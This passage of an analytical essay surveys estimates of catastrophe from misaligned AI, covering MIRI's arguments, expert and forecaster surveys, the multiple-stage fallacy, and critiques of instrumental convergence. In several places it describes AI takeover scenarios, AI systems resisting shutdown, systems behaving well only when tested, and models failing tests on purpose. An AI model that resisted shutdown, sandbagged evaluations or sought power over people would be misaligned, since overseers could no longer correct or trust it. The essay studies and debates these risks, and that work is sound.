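The most pessimistic well-known estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares also works. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky started out trying to build AGI and changed course when he realised how hard it could be to control. Alexander's 2023 list puts his estimate above 90%. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", complaining that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

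Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that life on Earth will end if the big AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. Their near certainty applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They want a global ban, and someone who accepts their whole argument but expects the ban to happen could give a much lower overall probability.

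Like Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares start from developers' lack of direct control over an AI's aims. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, since any of these could produce a red barn in training. Their main example is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans became clever enough to invent contraception. They argue that a superintelligence would similarly find better ways of satisfying its odd aims than doing what people want. It would also have a reason to remove humans, who would be using resources it could use and might interfere with its plans. They think humans would lose that conflict about as predictably as a person loses to a top chess program.

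The comparison with evolution supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Evolution could not anticipate contraception or train humans to avoid it, whereas developers can choose what to reward and can test a system in many unusual situations. These advantages don't make alignment easy, because a system that recognises a test may behave well only during tests. But they do make the outcome much less certain than that of a chess match against a machine. In *More Was Possible*, Collier also found the book less coherent than the pair's earlier writing, with premises that they don't fully explain.

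MacAskill's main reply is that researchers will have help from AI systems close to AGI, and might gain time by restricting those systems or even making deals with misaligned ones. He asks how anyone can be confident that all this work will be insufficient, to which another commenter responded by asking how anyone can be confident that it will be enough. That doubt is a good reason to worry, and perhaps to support a ban, but someone who doesn't know whether the work will be enough should give a middling probability of catastrophe, not one near 100%.

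Buck Shlegeris makes a similar objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thinks the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Yudkowsky and Soares think a takeover would almost certainly lead to human extinction, but Shlegeris mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that the chance is 25%, which would make his figure for extinction by that route roughly 9%.

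### Company heads and public figures

The most widely publicised estimates are often the most loosely defined. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and he included misuse and conflict between nations as well as faults in the AI itself. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar figure, 10–20%, for the much narrower outcome of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.

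### Who answers the surveys

In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. The result then depends heavily on whom the organisers ask.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median or group figure |
|---|---|---|
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| Samotsvety forecasters, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
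| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

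Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent the 2021 survey to about 117 people working on AI risk, and 44 replied. Few people who think the risk is negligible will take a job reducing it, so a high median in this group partly reflects how its members chose their work. They have also spent more time on the question than almost anyone else, which is a reason not to dismiss their answers.

This selection is stronger still in the February 2026 survey. The 59 respondents attended an invitation-only summit on existential security, and the organisers used only the answers of those who agreed to share them publicly. One critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine people answered 70% or more. The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count. Respondents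 also understood "disempowerment" differently. One excluded any future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The 25% figure is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of risk from unaligned AI, although AI probably accounts for much of it.

The 2023 survey reached a much broader group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those contacted took part. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% and the mean was 16.2%. The same survey can sound alarming or fairly calm, depending on whether people quote the mean or the 5% median. The question has no end date, and it covers misuse as well as misalignment.

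Small changes in wording also affected the answers. The organisers asked other participants about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median for this narrower outcome was 10%, double the median for the wider one, even though an outcome can't be more likely than a wider one that contains it. Chance differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap, but naming a cause may also make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Many of these researchers know a lot about building AI but may never have thought for long about whether it could take over the world.

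Forecasters disagree as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters debated one another for months, but their median probabilities of extinction from AI still ended up roughly a factor of ten apart. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI. Among individuals, leaving out seven who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

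Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, put the risk at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first. Lifland, a member, said that the group mostly chose people for good scores and reasonable comments, without any ideological test. He had expected a lot of scepticism about Carlsmith's report, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070. Good Judgment's superforecasters read the same report and gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by that date. A good record on short-range questions doesn't seem to lead forecasters towards either a high or a low estimate. The two groups disagreed about what would follow from advanced AI, but they were similarly confident about the technology itself. Samotsvety gave an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and Good Judgment's forecasters were about as confident that APS systems would be feasible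 by 2070.

A newer survey shows how much estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts who assumed rapid progress put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15%. These figures include deaths from misuse and leave out a takeover that kills few people, so they don't measure the risk from unaligned AI either. But the 2% and 10% estimates came from the same panel, so differences in who answered can't explain the fivefold gap.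 Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed so many people. Carlsmith's more optimistic reviewers doubted his later premises for the same reason.

### What language models answer

In November 2026 Kauk put the exact wording of the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Their answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause 88% of the time.

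The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. They had no web access during the test, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models probably learned the published estimates in training, and their developers' choices about alignment may have made the answers more similar. Aird warned that human estimators had seen one another's numbers, and this concern applies even more strongly to models that learned from much the same text.

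More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, a pattern that is harder to attribute to copying. Kauk's estimate for a typical model rises from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. However, newer models did not give higher answers than older ones, and price is only a rough guide to ability. As a more direct test, Kauk suggests leaving the published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether it still answers 10%.

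## Why do the calculations disagree, and does multiplying steps distort the answer?

Each of these estimates can be split into the chance that the relevant AI arrives before the end date and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

| | End date | AI arrives in time | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Within 100 years | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 2070 | 65% | 8% | 5% |
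| MacAskill, 2022 | 2100 | about 33% | 9% | 3% |
| Lifland, 2022 | 2100 | 80% | 44% | 35% |
| Soares | 2070 | 85% | 90% | 77% |

The comparison is rough, because the five have different kinds of AI and somewhat different outcomes in mind, and MacAskill's 33% is Lifland's inference from an endnote. Even so, they disagree much more about the chance of catastrophe after arrival than about the chance of arrival. The highest figure for arrival is 2.6 times the lowest, while the highest figure for catastrophe after arrival is 11 times the lowest. Soares's overall estimate is about 15 times Carlsmith's, and their disagreement about arrival accounts for a factor of only 1.3.

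### What happens when the AI looks close

In 2022, Lifland gave a 10–15% chance of transformative AI within ten years. He now belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also includes Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

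Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

Other forecasters are a little more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ord's range still extends past a century. But the deadlines in the table are 2070 or later, so anyone keeping the first number at 33% or 50% would now need a good reason.

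If the probability of arrival were 100% and the probability of catastrophe after arrival stayed the same, each person's overall estimate would rise to equal the second probability. MacAskill's estimate would triple, and Soares's would barely change. The highest of the five estimates would still be 11 times the lowest.

The second number may not stay where it was, though. It is an average over early and late arrivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 16% chance of catastrophe if the AI comes before 2040 and 4% if it comes later, and thinks a late arrival twice as likely:

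(1/3 × 16%) + (2/3 × 4%) = 8%

If this person learns that the AI will come early, they should change their estimate to 16%, even if none of their other views change. Soares appears to reason this way, since he told Carlsmith he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

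An early arrival also leaves more time for a catastrophe before the deadline. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's language models, which already encode a lot of information about what people value. But on balance an early date probably raises the second number, because alignment research and new laws take time.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith got his 8% by multiplying five numbers, and some of his reviewers thought the multiplication had made the answer too low, an error known as the *multiple stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky, in a piece of that name, discussed an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky was writing after Trump had passed four of the six, when Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing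 the other two and prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they multiply the probabilities of a series of stages. They underestimate how much success at the earlier stages should raise their estimates for the later ones. If Trump has already won four times, for example, he is probably more likely to win the next time. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they avoid giving any stage a very high probability because it feels overconfident, so a long enough list of stages can drive the answer towards zero.

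Small differences in the probability assigned to each step can greatly change the final estimate. If catastrophe requires six steps, the risk is 26% when each step has an 80% probability and 53% when each has a 90% probability. The result also depends on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or survival. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80% probability, then the chance of survival is 26% and the risk of catastrophe is 74%.

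The failure to update can do just as much damage. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 95% chance, or fairly safe, in which case each has a 50% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 72.5% likely, and multiplying six of those gives 15%. The right answer is the average of the two worlds:

½ × 0.95⁶ + ½ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 38%

If the first five steps have happened, the world is almost certainly the dangerous one, so the sixth step has a probability of about 93%. Few people would assign it such a high probability in advance.

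Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied probabilities for a long list of things that could go wrong with cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to revival because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy, which is reasonable, since one surprising election doesn't establish much about a method.

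### Did it happen to Carlsmith?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that multiplying steps does distort the answer. He wrote that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three steps, and 69% when he quickly put numbers on all six premises.

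He also listed conditions that humanity might need to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't his own estimates. He wanted Carlsmith to reconcile a list of conditions for catastrophe with a list of conditions for survival.

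Lifland made a related complaint in his review. He thought people should reason about AI the way good players approach a strategy board game, by looking for positions from which they can expect to win. A safe position might be one in which the major developers have agreed to slow down while trustworthy AI systems watch for dangerous ones. Readers who instead ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity tend to forget how many developers there are, and that every one of them has to be stopped or made safe. Carlsmith answered that to estimate the chance of a good future, he would have to consider misuse, other existential risks and much else outside his subject. Lifland accepted part of this but still wanted to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

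Carlsmith replied to Soares that multiplying is correct when an outcome really does need many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. He added that leaving necessary steps out of a short argument is as easy as adding unnecessary ones to a long one. His three-premise version came to about 5%, well below the 12.5% that Soares's rule predicts, though he built it to match the original. He doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk. He also argued that the three items on the survival list aren't all necessary, because humanity might well survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

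Carlsmith did concede one point in his replies to Soares. He said he had been thinking of revising his disempowerment premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment seemed more closely correlated than he had assumed. Moving that premise from 40% to 80% would have raised his total to about 10%, though the note announcing his higher estimate doesn't mention this revision.

The distortion is probably real, and three comparisons indicate its size. Soares's product rose by eight percentage points when he used three steps instead of six, and he said his actual probability was higher still. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, while his steps multiplied to 44%. The superforecasters' final medians gave 1% directly and 0.2% when multiplied, which is the largest of these gaps, at a factor of five. Carlsmith and Soares differ by a factor of 15, so most of their disagreement must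 be about AI and how people would respond to it.

### Prizes for a better calculation

Two funders offered prizes to improve estimates of the risk. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own estimate of a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates by enough. FTX went bankrupt that November, which ended the contest. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, asking about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It divided $225,000 among six essays.

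One of the winners, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses reference classes instead of a chain of steps. Reference classes are groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI closely enough to give a starting probability. Freitas-Groff asked how often a newly capable species drives others extinct, how often a threatening invention has wiped out humanity, and what share of resources governments and corporations control compared with individuals.

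The chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across the answers, with averages between 0.03% and 4% depending on how he combined them. The share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. He thought the chance of existential catastrophe should fall between the two, because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, while AI control of resources need not be bad.

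These starting points also depend on judgement. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions comes largely from the statistical rule Freitas-Groff chose. After *n* inventions without an extinction, his rule gives the next one a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% for ten inventions. Another standard rule, 1/(*n* + 2), gives 8.3% on the same evidence. The comparison with species is the most worrying of his classes, and its average is either 6.7% or 0.5%, depending on the type of average. He presented his estimates as a starting point and encouraged readers to adjust them. Still, they make it hard to defend an estimate of one in a million by appealing to history.

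Another winner, writing as Froolow, kept Carlsmith's steps but replaced each single number with a range of possible values. For example, if there are two steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The typical case is 9%, but the average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probability of each step, 50% by 50%. Most of the danger therefore comes from a minority of possible worlds, and it would be very useful to find out which world we are in. Until somebody does, the overall credence should still be 25%.

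Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the probability that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. They listed ten things that had to happen first, including cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production and no derailment by war or regulation, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. The geometric average is about 58% per step, the kind of cautious, middling number Yudkowsky warned about. An estimate of 0.4% looks very hard to defend now, even though their definition of transformative AGI was demanding. It required AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at or below human cost, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 concern mental work.

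### Thorstad's case that the figures are too high

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, and he has since argued, in a blog series called *Exaggerating the Risks* and in academic papers, that the case for large numbers is thin. His latest target is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

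- power would help agents with many different goals
- many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power
- they would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered

He accepts the first claim. Money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

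People usually bridge the gap by saying that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Examples of worse failures tend to come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand much more. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

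In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about an agent that can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can move among several states. If any set of rewards for these states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour entering the room as favour shutting down, because the room contains more states where a high reward might land. People conclude from this that most agents would resist being switched off.

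Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that the theorem may lead to an odd conclusion. Suppose designers add "Dreamland", a big network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the same counting of states, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as equally dull, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Designers also don't pick an AI's rewards at random, just as someone who helps an old lady across the road doesn't avoid robbing her by luck, even though it is easy to write down values that would favour robbery.

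This is a good criticism of the theorem as a source of probabilities. It weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because that argument doesn't require that a wide range of agents want so much power. Carlsmith wrote only that *some* deployed systems would seek power in harmful ways, and that *some* of this would scale to disempowerment. If 100 systems each had an independent 2% chance of having dangerous goals, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Real systems aren't independent, and one bad system among many good ones might achieve little, but these questions are about competition and control, and instrumental convergence can't settle them.

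The cancer question is also weak evidence, because it tests whether a model can give the right answer, and a model that understood people well enough to deceive them would be able to give it too. A model's answers to test questions do not always predict its behaviour, as with the models Ord described that failed a test on purpose.

Thorstad's argument also does not justify the 0.1% he gave the alignment premise in his review. Showing that nobody has established a claim is a reason to doubt it, but not a reason to put its probability that low. A reader who found all his objections convincing might reasonably cut Carlsmith's 40% for that premise to 10%, which would lower the 2021 total from 5% to a little over 1%.

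### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would come to agree if they talked for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which Open Philanthropy paid for. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, whom they found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. The participants read, forecast and argued with one another online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

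The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their estimates.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Dividing each group's overall estimate of catastrophe by its median gives a rough chance of catastrophe after such AI arrives of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Nearly all of the disagreement was about this later risk, as it is between Carlsmith and Soares. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other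 large mammals when humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the worried group's summary of its own position began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. Soares makes the same point when he lists the conditions for survival, and the sceptics may never have tried a calculation that starts from those conditions.

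The time horizon also mattered a good deal. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

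The organisers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, and a negative result would reassure the other side, but the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Otherwise, the groups were mostly waiting for different things. The worried participants wanted to see how alignment research turned out, while the sceptics were watching for new lethal technologies and for AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.
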